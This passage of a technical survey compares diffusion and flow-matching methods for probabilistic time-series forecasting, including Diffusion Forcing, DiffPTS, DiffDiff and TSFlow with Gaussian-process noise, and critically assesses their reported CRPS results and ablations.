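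y ← y − η∇E(y) + √(2ηγ) · ξ

where η is the step size, ξ is Gaussian noise and γ controls how much of it to add. Unlike ordinary diffusion sampling, this works directly on clean values. With γ = 0, it simply searches for a window with low energy.

TSDiff has no formula for log p(y), so it uses the negative of the denoising loss instead. Averaging that loss over many noise levels would be slow, so Kollovieh and colleagues use the single level whose loss is closest to the average, chosen once per dataset. They ran 20 refinement steps, compared with 100 diffusion steps for a new forecast.

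The added noise generally helped when the original was a point forecast, since it creates some spread. For DeepAR and a Transformer, which already produce a distribution, the version without noise did better when combined with the quantile loss. But refinement depends on the quality of the original forecast, and it doesn't sample from the correct predictive distribution even if the density is perfect. In the AR(1) example, the right point forecast after a last value of 1.5 is 1.2. Refining it with half the squared error as R, λ = γ = 1 and enough small steps would give a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The energy treats both the observation and the forecast as uncertain, so it pulls them towards the long-run mean of 0.

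### Diffusion Forcing: a noise level for every time step

TimeGrad finishes one time step before starting the next, and CSDI keeps all future steps at the same noise level. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, allow anything in between. During training, every time step h gets its own randomly chosen noise level k_h:

L = E Σ_h ‖ε_h − ε_θ(y_{h,k_h}, k_h, r_{h−1})‖²

This loss resembles TimeGrad's, but the recurrent state r_{h−1} summarizes noisy earlier values and their noise levels instead of clean values. Noise acts as a partial mask, leaving a value fully visible when there is none and hiding it completely at the highest level.

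After training, the user chooses a schedule for lowering the noise. The table shows a schedule for three future time steps, each denoised in only two steps. Its entries are the share of denoising still to be done.

| Pass | First future step | Second future step | Third future step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
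| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a staggered denoising schedule, the near future becomes clear first, while the distant future stays uncertain for longer. For 24 future steps and 100 diffusion steps, this schedule needs 123 passes, compared with 2,400 for finishing each time step in turn and 100 for denoising them all together.

The schedule also affects accuracy, because the recurrent network passes information only forward in time. In the two-step AR(1) forecast, the best estimate of the first step should rise by 0.20 when the noisy second step is one unit higher. A forward-only network cannot make this adjustment, so denoising both steps at the same noise level gives the wrong joint distribution. If the second step stays pure noise until the first is clean, it contains no information about the first, and the network loses nothing by ignoring it. Chen and colleagues report that a forward-only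 model trained with equal noise levels generated poor sequences. Their explanation is that a little uncertainty about an early step should mean much more uncertainty about a later one.

The method can also limit the build-up of errors. When a forecaster feeds its own earlier samples back into the network, it can label them as slightly noisy so that the network doesn't treat them as exact. Chen and colleagues generated videos longer than those used in training, at lengths where ordinary next-step models diverged.

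They also prove that the loss optimizes a reweighted lower bound on the log probability of the data, averaged over noise levels, and that under further conditions it does so for every combination of levels at once. With 24 time steps and 100 diffusion steps, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, so the network is trained on only a tiny fraction of them and has to generalize to the rest.

### ARMD: using the series as the diffusion sequence

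ARMD (auto-regressive moving diffusion), a model included in the survey by Su and colleagues, removes the separation between time steps and diffusion steps in another way. Its forward process slides the future window back towards the past instead of adding Gaussian noise to it. If the context is (1, 2, 3) and the future is (4, 5, 6), the successive states are (4, 5, 6), (3, 4, 5), (2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3). The process therefore ends at the observed context, and every intermediate state is a real stretch of the series.

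A network learns to estimate the future window from any of these states, and sampling moves forward from the context. Because this starting point is already informative, the network's task is easier than if it started from noise. But the starting point is also fixed, so ARMD, like TEDM with its deterministic rule, gives only one future per context unless the sampler adds randomness along the way. The spread of the forecasts then depends on how much randomness the sampler adds.

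## Does it help to adapt the noising process to the series being forecast?

Electricity demand is higher in some seasons than in others, and an exchange rate can be calm for months and then swing widely. An ordinary diffusion forecaster starts every forecast from the same standard Gaussian, whatever the recent level and variance of the series, so its denoiser must infer both from the context. A perfect denoiser could do this if the noising process erased almost all of the signal, but a real one may do it poorly when the series leaves the range of the training data. If most training values lay between −2 and 2 and the series has since drifted to 4, the denoiser has to move samples further than it usually did in training.

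Several recent models make a quick first forecast and build it into the noising process, so the denoiser only has to correct that forecast.

### Starting from a first forecast

The first forecast consists of a mean f and sometimes a variance g for each future step and series, both computed from the context. Ye and colleagues, who proposed DiffPTS, compare four earlier designs. The last column of the table shows each design applied to the running example, where the next value has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, assuming the first forecast is correct.

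| Model | What the model adds noise to | Where sampling starts | Start in the example (mean, standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | Future values y | Standard Gaussian | 0, 1 |
| TMDM (2024) | Future values y | Gaussian with mean f, variance 1 | 1.2, 1 |
| D3U (2025) | Errors y − f | Standard Gaussian, then add f | 1.2, 1 |
| RDIT (2025) | Scaled errors (y − f)/s | Standard Gaussian, then multiply by s and add f | 1.2, 0.6 |
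| NsDiff (2025) | Future values y | Gaussian with mean f, variance g | 1.2, 0.6 |

TMDM's noising process ends at a Gaussian whose mean is a Transformer's forecast. D3U trains a point forecaster, freezes it, and uses diffusion only to model its errors. The two noising processes differ only by a shift, since subtracting the forecast from TMDM's noisy values gives D3U's. RDIT also divides the errors by their standard deviation on the training data. This puts them on the right scale on average, but that divisor doesn't change when the series moves from a calm period to a turbulent one.

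NsDiff trains a network to predict the variance from the context. The training target is the variance of the true future values within a sliding window, which is not the same as uncertainty. If a series always alternates between 1 and −1, its variance within a window is about 1, although the next value is certain. On flat stretches, the target can be far too small. Ye and colleagues found targets as low as 0.0000006 in the ETTm1 test data, where the variance DiffPTS learned never fell below 0.005.

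One formula covers all these designs if they share an ordinary noise schedule:

y_k = √a_k · y + (1 − √a_k) · f + √((1 − a_k) · g) · ε

With f = 0 and g = 1, this is ordinary diffusion. As the signal share a_k falls, the noisy value moves towards f, not towards 0. With f = 1.2 and g = 0.36 in the running example, the noisy values have mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6 at every noise level. The denoiser then has no level or scale to restore, only the ways in which the future differs from independent Gaussians. (NsDiff's own schedule also mixes the measured variance of the future into the training noise.)

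### A likelihood bound that includes the first forecast

The four earlier designs train f and g separately from the denoiser, with targets that their designers chose. Ye and colleagues instead derive a training loss for all three networks from the bound on the log score. The prior-matching part, a constant in ordinary diffusion, now compares the noised future at the last step with a Gaussian of mean f and variance g, so it depends on both networks. The reconstruction part also depends on g, because the variance of the final denoising step is proportional to g. The full bound is

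−log p(y) ≤ C + Σ_k γ_k · E‖ε − ε_θ‖² + (a_K / 2) · Σ_i (y_i − f_i)² / g_i + ½ Σ_i log g_i

where i runs over the future values, C is a constant, and the schedule determines the weights γ_k. Ye and colleagues drop γ_k and a_K, much as Ho and colleagues dropped the weights in ordinary diffusion. What remains is the usual denoising loss plus, up to a constant, the log score of a Gaussian with mean f and variance g. DiffPTS minimizes the sum, so g needs no target of its own. A variance that is too small makes the squared-error term large, and one that is too large raises the logarithm.

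The bound's support for the Gaussian term depends on the schedule. The exact weight on the squared error is 0.41 with the 20 steps that DiffPTS uses, but would be about 0.00002 with the 1,000 steps that Ho and colleagues used. When Ye and colleagues trained with the exact weights, CRPS rose from 0.374 to 0.406 on ETTh1 and changed by less than 0.01 on ETTm1 and exchange rates.

### How much of the improvement comes from diffusion?

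Ye and colleagues tested DiffPTS on nine datasets with a context of 168 steps and a horizon of 192, or 32 for the weekly influenza-like illness (ILI) dataset. They drew 100 samples per forecast. The eight competitors were TimeGrad, CSDI, TimeDiff, Diffusion-TS and the four models in the table above. DiffPTS had the lowest CRPS on every dataset, but all eight competitors are diffusion models, so the ranking alone can't show whether diffusion was necessary for that accuracy.

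An ablation in the same paper gives more direct evidence on that question. Ye and colleagues trained only f and g, using the Gaussian log score, and drew forecasts from that Gaussian without denoising. The table compares this Gaussian forecaster with the full model and with NsDiff, whose networks for f and g have the same design.

| Dataset | CRPS, Gaussian alone | CRPS, full DiffPTS | CRPS, NsDiff | Reduction from adding diffusion |
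|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 0.392 | 14% |
| ETTh2 | 0.369 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 4% |
| ETTm1 | 0.387 | 0.329 | 0.346 | 15% |
| ETTm2 | 0.288 | 0.254 | 0.256 | 12% |
| Electricity | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.290 | 11% |
| Exchange rates | 0.346 | 0.275 | 0.324 | 21% |
| ILI | 0.888 | 0.731 | 0.806 | 18% |
| Solar | 0.190 | 0.173 | 0.300 | 9% |
| Traffic | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.378 | 3% |

The plain Gaussian beat all eight competing diffusion models on Electricity, Solar and Traffic. It also beat TimeGrad, CSDI, TimeDiff and Diffusion-TS on all nine datasets. On Traffic, DiffPTS improved on NsDiff by 0.108, and the Gaussian alone accounts for 0.101 of that. On ETTh1, however, the Gaussian was worse than NsDiff, and DiffPTS needed diffusion to beat it.

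Adding diffusion reduced CRPS by about 12% on average, but some of the individual reductions are uncertain because the Gaussian's results varied considerably over three training runs. Its error bar was nearly as large as its gap to the full model on ETTh1 (±0.049) and ILI (±0.152), and larger than the gap on ETTh2. On Electricity and Traffic, the error bars were much smaller than the gaps.

The reduction also mixes two effects, because Ye and colleagues removed denoising from both training and sampling. In the full model, the denoising loss helps to train f and g, since the noisy values depend on them, so the ablation can't isolate how much the sampling steps add. Drawing directly from the full model's endpoint would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that test. The full model also gave better point forecasts, with a mean squared error on Traffic of 0.456 compared with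 0.626 for the Gaussian alone, so at least part of diffusion's contribution is a better centre for the forecast distribution rather than a better shape.

However, the plain Gaussian leaves out the dependence between future steps. Denoising can restore it, but average CRPS does not measure this possible advantage of diffusion.

Joint training explains some of the advantage over earlier models. With the same networks and schedule, training f and g first and then freezing them gave a CRPS of 0.404 on ETTh1, compared with 0.374 for joint training. On ETTm1, the difference was only 0.002. The choice of mean forecaster also mattered. D3U, which uses a network that divides the context into patches, had a CRPS of 0.447 on ETTh1. Using the DiffPTS loss and adding a variance network lowered this to 0.349, below the CRPS of DiffPTS itself.

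Adopting the DiffPTS loss lowered the CRPS of all four earlier models on every dataset. Long-term drift does not seem to explain all of these gains. Ye and colleagues split the datasets by how far the mean and variance of a 168-step window depart from their training values. RDIT improved by 22.6% on the less stable datasets and 7.1% on the others, but D3U improved by similar amounts on both, 36.5% and 32.1%. Solar was the most stable dataset by this measure, yet D3U improved by 63% on it and NsDiff by 34%. Solar output varies far more at noon than at night, so a variance that follows the time of day is useful even without long-term drift.

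Small differences between the models should be interpreted cautiously. When Ye and colleagues compared samplers using a separate evaluation script, DiffPTS with its usual 20-step sampler had a CRPS of 0.422 on ETTh1, rather than 0.374. That difference is more than twice the difference between DiffPTS and NsDiff on the same dataset.

### An endpoint that is mostly signal

DiffPTS uses 20 diffusion steps, with β_k rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Ho and colleagues spread the same range over 1,000 steps. The product of the 20 factors 1 − β_k is 0.82, so 82% of the signal variance remains at the last step. Ye and colleagues give the same figure.

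Unless the first forecast is good, the final noisy values in training therefore have a different distribution from the values where sampling starts. In the running example, ordinary diffusion with this schedule would train its denoiser on final noisy values with mean 1.08 and standard deviation 0.69, but start sampling from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even with a perfect denoiser, ancestral sampling would give forecasts with a mean of about 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, instead of 1.2 and 0.6.

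This affects two other ablations. With f fixed at 0, CRPS rose to 0.553 on ETTh1 and 0.544 on Electricity, far worse than the plain Gaussian. With g fixed at 1, it rose to 0.416 and 0.389. Ye and colleagues present these results as support for learning the mean and variance, but a sampler that starts from the wrong distribution, with only 20 small steps to recover, would do badly anyway. The ablations don't show how much a learned endpoint would help a model whose schedule erases the signal.

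Ye and colleagues also varied the number of steps. These results come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Diffusion steps | Signal variance left | ETTh1 | Electricity | ETTm2 | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian alone, earlier runs) | – | 0.437 | 0.245 | 0.288 | 0.346 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.377 | 0.218 | 0.274 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 36% | 0.432 | 0.259 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
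| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.552 | 0.498 | 0.554 | 0.639 |

With 1,000 steps, the endpoint no longer contains the signal, but the forecasts were much worse than the plain Gaussian's on all four datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the denoiser must learn more noise levels from the same limited data. They also trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data). A single step gave 0.387 on ETTh1 and 0.232 on Electricity, close to the results for 20 steps. DiffPTS therefore works best when diffusion only lightly corrects a Gaussian forecast.

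A light correction can misstate probabilities when the distribution of future values is far from Gaussian. Suppose the next value is 0 with probability 95% and 10 with probability 5%, like a rare price spike, and that f and g exactly match the true mean and variance, 0.5 and 4.75. After 20 noising steps, the values still form two clusters, around 0.05 and 9.1. But the sampler starts from a single Gaussian, and only about 2.3% of its draws fall on the side that leads to 10, so even a perfect denoiser would give the spike less than half its true probability.

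The same problem weakens the dependence between time steps. Ye and colleagues argue that the denoising steps can capture this dependence even though the endpoint has none. But in the two-step AR(1) example, where the future values have a correlation of 0.62, a perfect denoiser with this schedule and the right f and g would produce samples with a correlation of only about 0.3. Fully erasing the signal would remove this error. An endpoint with the right correlations would also remove it, which is one reason to consider using a Gaussian process as the endpoint.

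The paper doesn't show whether the competitors had the same problem. Its appendix lists a standard linear schedule for D3U and RDIT and a special one for NsDiff, but gives no schedule for the other five. All eight ran with their default settings, and the paper doesn't state how many steps those settings use. If D3U used the same 20 steps, starting from a variance of 1 would have put it at a disadvantage similar to that of the ablation with g fixed at 1.

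### Removing the weakest patterns first

The intermediate noising steps can also follow the structure of the series without changing the endpoint. *A Decomposable Forward Process in Diffusion Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (Caldas, Kumar and Soares, 2026) splits each series into components that add up to the original, such as its strongest cycles plus a remainder. The split uses either a Fourier transform, which finds regular cycles, or wavelets, which can also capture patterns that change over time. The process then adds noise to one component at a time, from the weakest to the strongest.

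Write the components as c_1, …, c_M, in order of their average squared size e_1 < … < e_M. While component m is being noised, the noisy series is

√a_k · c_m + Σ_{n>m} c_n + √(e_1 + … + e_m − a_k · e_m) · ε

Partway through noising, the stronger components are still clean, and noise of equal variance has replaced the weaker ones. Suppose a daily cycle makes up 70% of the variance of a series, a weekly cycle 20% and the remainder 10%. The signal-to-noise ratio is 9 after noise replaces the remainder, and 2.3 after it also replaces the weekly cycle. Sampling runs in reverse, so it generates the daily cycle first and adds the weaker components later. Sampling requires the sizes e_m of the future components, which the sampler estimates from the context. This estimate works only if the cycles keep roughly the same strength over the forecast period.

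Caldas and colleagues added the process to four existing diffusion models, including CSDI and SSSD, and tested them on six datasets. Their results are more mixed than their claim that it consistently improves the forecasts. The wavelet version lowered the mean squared error in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in four. The Fourier version lowered it in 16 and raised it in eight. For CSDI on ETTm1, the error was 1.123 with ordinary noising, 0.659 with the Fourier version and 1.609 with the wavelet version.

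The noise schedule may again explain part of the improvement. The listed settings for ordinary noising, 200 linear steps from 0.001 to 0.02, leave about 12% of the signal variance at the endpoint. For their own process, Caldas and colleagues recommend a schedule that leaves at most 10% of each component. If they followed this advice in the main tests, some of the improvement could come from leaving less signal at the endpoint.

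On real data, the paper reports only point errors, calculated from the median of the samples. It reports CRPS only for artificial series made of three sine waves. Ordinary noising scored 0.055 on these series, while Fourier noising scored 0.045 when correctly set to three components and 0.083 when set to four. This is little evidence that Fourier noising improves predictive distributions.

### Removing the predictable part first

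Su, Tian and Song (2026), in *Differencing the Diffusion Trajectory toward Uncertain Components for Time Series Forecasting*, reason almost the other way round. The context already reveals the level and trend of a series, so their model, DiffDiff, removes these early and keeps rapid changes visible for longer. Its noising formula is

y_k = √a_k · A_k y + √(1 − a_k) · ε, with A_k = (1 − λ_k) · I + λ_k · D

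Here I leaves the series unchanged, and D replaces each value by its second difference, y_h − 2y_{h−1} + y_{h−2}. The weight λ_k rises from 0 to 0.5 over the diffusion steps. A straight line has second differences of zero, so at λ_k = 0.5 the process halves it. A series that alternates between 1 and −1 has second differences of 4 and −4, so the process multiplies it by 2.5. The noise is the same in both cases, so fast changes stand out more clearly than slow ones. The endpoint is still a standard Gaussian, because a_k falls almost to zero.

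The denoiser compensates by taking the past values and their step-to-step changes as input, and a learned gate adjusts the weight of the changes at each diffusion step. DiffDiff also generates the last 48 observed values along with the future, so that the differences connect the observed values to the future ones.

The idea depends on rapid changes being harder to predict. Su and colleagues checked this with two point forecasters and found a weak relationship. The average rank correlation between a value's second difference and the forecast error was about 0.13 to 0.14. Errors were about 1.6 times as large in the quarter of cases with the sharpest changes as in the quarter with the mildest.

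DiffDiff was tested on seven datasets with a context of 96 steps and horizons from 96 to 720. It had the best result in 53 of 84 comparisons with six other diffusion models, including 18 of the 28 that used CRPS. The paper also changes the noising process and the denoiser separately, which makes the source of the improvement clearer than in the DiffPTS experiment.

| CRPS | Neither change | New noising only | New denoiser only | Both (DiffDiff) |
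|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, horizon 96 | 0.193 | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| ETTm2, horizon 96 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Traffic, horizon 192 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Exchange rates, horizon 720 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.363 | 0.327 |

The new noising process accounts for most of the gain in the first three rows, and the new denoiser adds little. At the longest horizon, the two changes work better together.

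The best choice still depends on the series. On Solar with a horizon of 192, TMDM had a CRPS of 0.123, compared with 0.191 for DiffDiff. Using third differences instead of second differences reduced DiffDiff's CRPS on Solar from 0.189 to 0.122 at a horizon of 720, but raised it from 0.327 to 0.726 on exchange rates. The rankings of the earlier models also vary between experiments. TMDM was the strongest competitor in these tests, with 16 best results to NsDiff's eight, but NsDiff had beaten it on all nine datasets in the DiffPTS experiment.

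Two design choices could make DiffDiff's forecasts too narrow. It samples with ten deterministic steps, which were too few to give the right spread in the running example, even with a perfect denoiser. It also standardizes each training window by that window's own mean and standard deviation. When forecasting, it predicts a single mean and standard deviation and applies them to all the samples. A perfect denoiser would then give every sample path the same average over the generated window. The paths could rise and fall at different times, but there would be almost no uncertainty about the total, which a hospital needs to know to plan a month's staffing.

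## Can a Gaussian process replace the white noise?

The models in the last section changed the mean and sometimes the variance of the starting noise, but they all used white noise, which is drawn independently at each time step. A Gaussian process can instead supply noise in which neighbouring values resemble one another. If the process is also conditioned on the observed past, the sampler starts from a complete forecast.

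### What independent noise does to a correlated series

Independent noise hides some patterns in a series much faster than others. Suppose 24 consecutive values of the AR(1) series, in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, are noised to a_k = 0.5. In their average, the signal still has 7.3 times the variance of the noise, because independent errors largely cancel. In the fastest pattern, where values alternate up and down, it has only 0.13 times the variance of the noise. The denoiser can therefore still detect the overall level when noise has hidden almost all of the relation between one hour and the next.

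This order isn't necessarily bad, and Caldas and colleagues impose a similar one on purpose. But *Structured Noise Modeling for Enhanced Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) suggests that a denoiser trained this way may mainly remove artificial jitter instead of learning realistic fine detail. If the noise has the same correlations as the series, signal and noise are equally strong in every pattern at a_k = 0.5.

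Irregular observation times are a second reason to use correlated noise. Two temperature readings taken a minute apart should be nearly equal, but independent noise shifts each one separately, regardless of the time between them.

### Adding noise to a whole function

Biloš, Rasul and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Temporal Data as Continuous Functions with Stochastic Process Diffusion*, treat a series as measurements of a continuous function and add a random function to it. For any set of observation times, a kernel gives the covariance matrix Σ of the noise. They factor it as Σ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and change the noising formula to

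y_k = √a_k · y + √(1 − a_k) · Lε

where ε is still independent Gaussian noise. They use either a squared exponential kernel, which gives smooth noise, or the exponential kernel of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) process, which gives rougher noise. With several series, each gets its own independent noise function, and the denoiser has to learn how the series move together.

The loss hardly changes. In the bound on the log score, the squared error of the model's mean is now weighted by Σ⁻¹. That error is L times the error in ε, so the two factors cancel and leave

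L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(y_k, observation times, k, context)‖²

To sample, the model draws y_K from the Gaussian process and denoises as before, except that it multiplies the estimated noise by L and draws any fresh noise from the same process. A forecast can cover any set of future times, since the kernel gives the covariance between any two times. With the kernel from the AR(1) example, noise values a hundredth of a step apart have a correlation of 0.998.

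Multiplying the noising formula by L⁻¹ shows what has changed:

L⁻¹y_k = √a_k · L⁻¹y + √(1 − a_k) · ε

Diffusion with Gaussian-process noise is ordinary diffusion applied to the transformed series L⁻¹y, where LLᵀ is the noise covariance. In the AR(1) example with matching OU noise, the transformed values after the first are the scaled one-step forecast errors, (y_h − 0.8y_{h−1})/0.6. These are independent with variance 1, so the denoiser has no correlation left to learn. A perfect denoiser would give the same forecasts with white or Gaussian-process noise, so any benefit must come from an easier learning problem or smaller sampling errors.

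The kernel can also be too smooth. Suppose the noise comes from a squared exponential kernel that gives neighbours a correlation of 0.8, the same as in the AR(1) series. In the fastest alternating pattern of a long series, this noise has about a thousandth of the AR(1) series' variance. The noise matches the signal in that pattern only when a_k has fallen to about 0.001, so a short schedule would leave rough detail in the endpoint.

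### Does correlated noise help?

Biloš and colleagues compared white noise with Gaussian-process noise on six artificial datasets. On smooth series, Gaussian-process noise gave much better log scores. For a predator-prey system, the score fell from −3.5 to −9.4 (lower is better). On two rough datasets, including one generated by an OU process, the choice of noise made no clear difference.

A better log score did not always mean more realistic samples. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic process with smooth paths, OU noise improved the score from 1.5 to −6.7. But a classifier could tell real Lorenz series from generated ones with only about 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing, for both independent and squared exponential noise. The log score of a smooth series is probably very sensitive to slight jitter that is otherwise hard to detect.

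On electricity data, the model with Gaussian-process noise had a normalized root mean squared error of 0.045, compared with 0.064 for TimeGrad. The noise may not explain the whole improvement, because the new model also generates the whole horizon at once, while TimeGrad generates it step by step. The cleanest comparison uses CSDI to fill gaps in intensive-care records, with only the noise changed. When the data kept their actual measurement times, Gaussian-process noise reduced the error from 0.658 to 0.636 with half the values missing and from 0.839 to 0.811 with 90% missing. Both reductions, about 3%, were statistically significant, but with 10% missing the difference could have been chance. These errors are for point estimates, so they don't show whether the predicted distributions improved.

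In another test, the diffusion model filled in curves drawn from Gaussian processes with varying kernels. Its quantile loss was 0.737, compared with 0.845 for the true model. Biloš and colleagues take this as a sign that the diffusion model had learned the process. But quantile loss is proper, so no forecaster should beat the true model on average. The gap suggests that the two numbers are not comparable.

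They also found that the kernel affects the smoothness of the sample paths but not the marginal distributions, which the model learned with every kernel they tried. Average CRPS depends only on the marginals, so it could fail to measure the main benefit of correlated noise.

Correlated noise can replace white noise without a formal Gaussian process. *Elucidated Rolling Diffusion Models for Probabilistic Forecasting of Complex Dynamics* (2025) combines the previous step's noise with a fresh random draw, so that the noise at neighbouring steps has a correlation of 0.71. This is AR(1) noise, which is OU noise sampled at even intervals. The correlated noise gave better forecasts of simulated fluid flow than independent noise.

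### TSFlow: starting from a Gaussian-process forecast

The noise used by Biloš and colleagues is correlated over time, but its distribution doesn't depend on the observed past. TSFlow, the flow-matching model of Kollovieh and colleagues, conditions the Gaussian process on the observed past.

1. Subtract the recent average from the context and compute the Gaussian-process forecast, using the formulas for the mean and covariance given earlier.
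2. Draw a future from this forecast and attach it to the observed past. This is the starting point z.
3. Train the network with the usual flow-matching loss, using z in place of white noise. The network also receives the context as an input.
4. To forecast, draw a new z and follow the learned velocity for 32 Euler steps.

Kollovieh and colleagues try three kernels. They use the same length scales for every dataset instead of fitting the kernel settings to each one, and they measure time in units that make one period of the data equal to π. For hourly data with a daily period, this gives the following correlations.

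| Kernel | 1 hour apart | 12 hours apart | 24 hours apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Periodic | 0.98 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The kernel is chosen using validation data. Under the periodic kernel, the same hour has the same value every day, so conditioning the process on one full day with no observation noise gives a forecast that repeats that day.

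Unconditional generation has no context, so the starting noise comes from the Gaussian process without conditioning. Kollovieh and colleagues use mini-batch optimal transport to pair starting draws with nearby real series. Gaussian-process draws already have some of the shape of real series, which makes close pairs easier to find. On four datasets, the OU and squared exponential kernels clearly reduced the distance between starting draws and data for short windows, but their advantage faded as the windows grew. The periodic kernel reduced the distance most and kept its advantage for longer windows.

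### Fewer steps for generating series

The table shows the 2-Wasserstein distance between generated and real series for unconditional models that differ only in their starting noise.

| Dataset | White noise, 4 evaluations | OU, 4 evaluations | White noise, 16 evaluations | OU, 16 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.93 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| KDDCup (air quality) | 27.3 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
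| Solar | 5.19 | 4.56 | 4.50 | 4.40 |
| Traffic | 7.52 | 7.28 | 7.17 | 6.99 |
| UberTLC (ride pickups) | 62.0 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 64.9 |

The OU start came closer to the data than white noise on all eight datasets, at both 4 and 16 evaluations, although some gaps were tiny. On four of them, it came closer with 4 evaluations than white noise did with 16.

This distance is an imperfect guide, however. On UberTLC it rose with more evaluations, even though the solver was more accurate. One possible reason is that a distance calculated from a finite number of samples can be lower for series that vary too little, which samplers with few steps tend to produce.

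Kollovieh and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained a linear forecaster on generated series and measured its CRPS on real ones. White noise did better than the OU and squared exponential kernels on seven of the eight datasets, while the periodic kernel was best on six. Starting from noise that generally resembles the data therefore isn't enough for a forecaster to learn how the future depends on the past, but noise with the right period seems to help.

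### The same forecaster with different starting noise

For forecasting, changing only the starting noise of TSFlow gave these CRPS values:

| Dataset | White noise | OU | Squared exponential | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Exchange rates | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| KDDCup | 0.303 | 0.288 | 0.296 | 0.278 |
| M4 (hourly) | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
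| Solar | 0.350 | 0.344 | 0.343 | 0.339 |
| Traffic | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| UberTLC | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Wikipedia | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

On five of the eight datasets, the Gaussian process made almost no difference. The improvement on Solar was smaller than the variation between white-noise training runs (±0.016), and on M4 the results for the best two kernels varied by ±0.006 to ±0.008. The clearest gain was 8%, on KDDCup with the periodic kernel. Even on that dataset, the OU version scored 0.273 in a separate ablation and 0.288 here, a difference as large as the OU version's gain over white noise.

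That ablation helps explain the small effects. Kollovieh and colleagues started from a basic model without lag features, which are extra inputs from further back, such as the value at the same hour a week ago. Replacing white noise with the OU start lowered this model's CRPS from 0.058 to 0.049 on Electricity, from 0.133 to 0.107 on Traffic and from 0.199 to 0.161 on UberTLC. In the full model, which has lag features, the advantage disappears on these three datasets. The Gaussian process uses only the context, which the network also receives, so it adds no new information. It seems to make the network's task easier, but lag features make that help unnecessary.

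The correlations may not be essential either. Kollovieh and colleagues also tried starting from a seasonal naive forecast plus independent noise. Its scores were within 0.005 of the OU start's on five datasets, but clearly worse on KDDCup (0.321 against 0.273) and M4 (0.036 against 0.025).

*Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (Hu, Han and Liu, 2026) shows why a better starting mean need not change the final forecast. A flow can include a point forecast in the starting noise, subtract it from the data, or add it to the velocity. Once the positions are shifted to match, the ideal velocity fields differ only by the point forecast. The choice affects how easily the network learns, but a perfect network would produce the same distribution in all three cases.

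### Conditioning after training

An unconditional TSFlow model can also forecast, but it has to find starting noise that leads to the observed past. It repeats

z ← z + η · [∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(y_obs | z)] + √(2η) · ξ

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The Gaussian process gives log p(z) exactly. For the other term, the model runs a few Euler steps from z and applies the quantile loss to the part of the result that covers the past. It then uses the same kind of guidance as TSDiff while solving the ODE.

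Like ScoreGrad's corrector step, this update needs many repetitions to reach the right distribution. Kollovieh and colleagues use four, with η = 0.005 and the noise halved, so the random part moves each value by only about 0.1 in total. The result is a slightly adjusted version of the original draw rather than a sample from the posterior. The adjustment lowered CRPS from 0.096 to 0.089 on Traffic but raised it from 0.371 to 0.464 on Solar. Training with the context worked better on most datasets, most clearly on Wikipedia, where the CRPS was 0.207 with the OU kernel and 0.291 for the unconditional model.

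### When values are missing

Starting from a Gaussian process adds little computing time when every window has the same observation times, because the model can reuse the same matrices. Forecasting the solar dataset took 1.5% longer than with white noise. If each series has gaps in different places, each needs its own matrices.

*MissPath-FM* (Zhang, 2026), a flow-matching model for incomplete series, starts from linear interpolation plus independent noise by default. Constructing a Gaussian-process start took 23 to 39 times as long, and the result was sensitive to the kernel. The Gaussian process has an advantage in long gaps, where interpolation has few nearby observations to use and independent noise treats the errors at neighbouring times as unrelated. Zhang recommends it only for short, smooth series.

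A fixed kernel can also work poorly when recent data are missing. When Kollovieh and colleagues removed the most recent half of the context, TSFlow's CRPS on exchange rates rose from about 0.008 to 0.056, compared with 0.020 for TSDiff. This may be because exchange rates tend to stay near their last value, while the OU kernel forecasts a return to the recent average.

### MercerFlow: changing the coordinates

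*MercerFlow* (Kuleshov, Serov and Zaytsev, 2026) keeps the Gaussian-process start but uses a much simpler network. TSFlow uses state-space layers to handle correlations along the series, whereas MercerFlow first transforms the series into coordinates that are uncorrelated under the kernel, so that a small ordinary network can process them.

The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, K = ΦΛΦᵀ. For two values with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the coordinates are their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The first coordinate has variance 1.8, the second has 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. MercerFlow applies the same transformation, c = Φᵀy, to a window of 192 past and 192 future values. It learns the flow between the transformed start and the transformed series, then converts the result back.

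This is only a rotation, so it preserves all distances and the loss. Kuleshov and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent, with a suitable random initialization, would learn the same flow in any rotated coordinates. Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the coordinates can matter. Consistent with this, CRPS in their ETTh1 experiments varied less across five coordinate systems with gradient descent (0.224 to 0.226) than with Adam (0.188 to 0.192).

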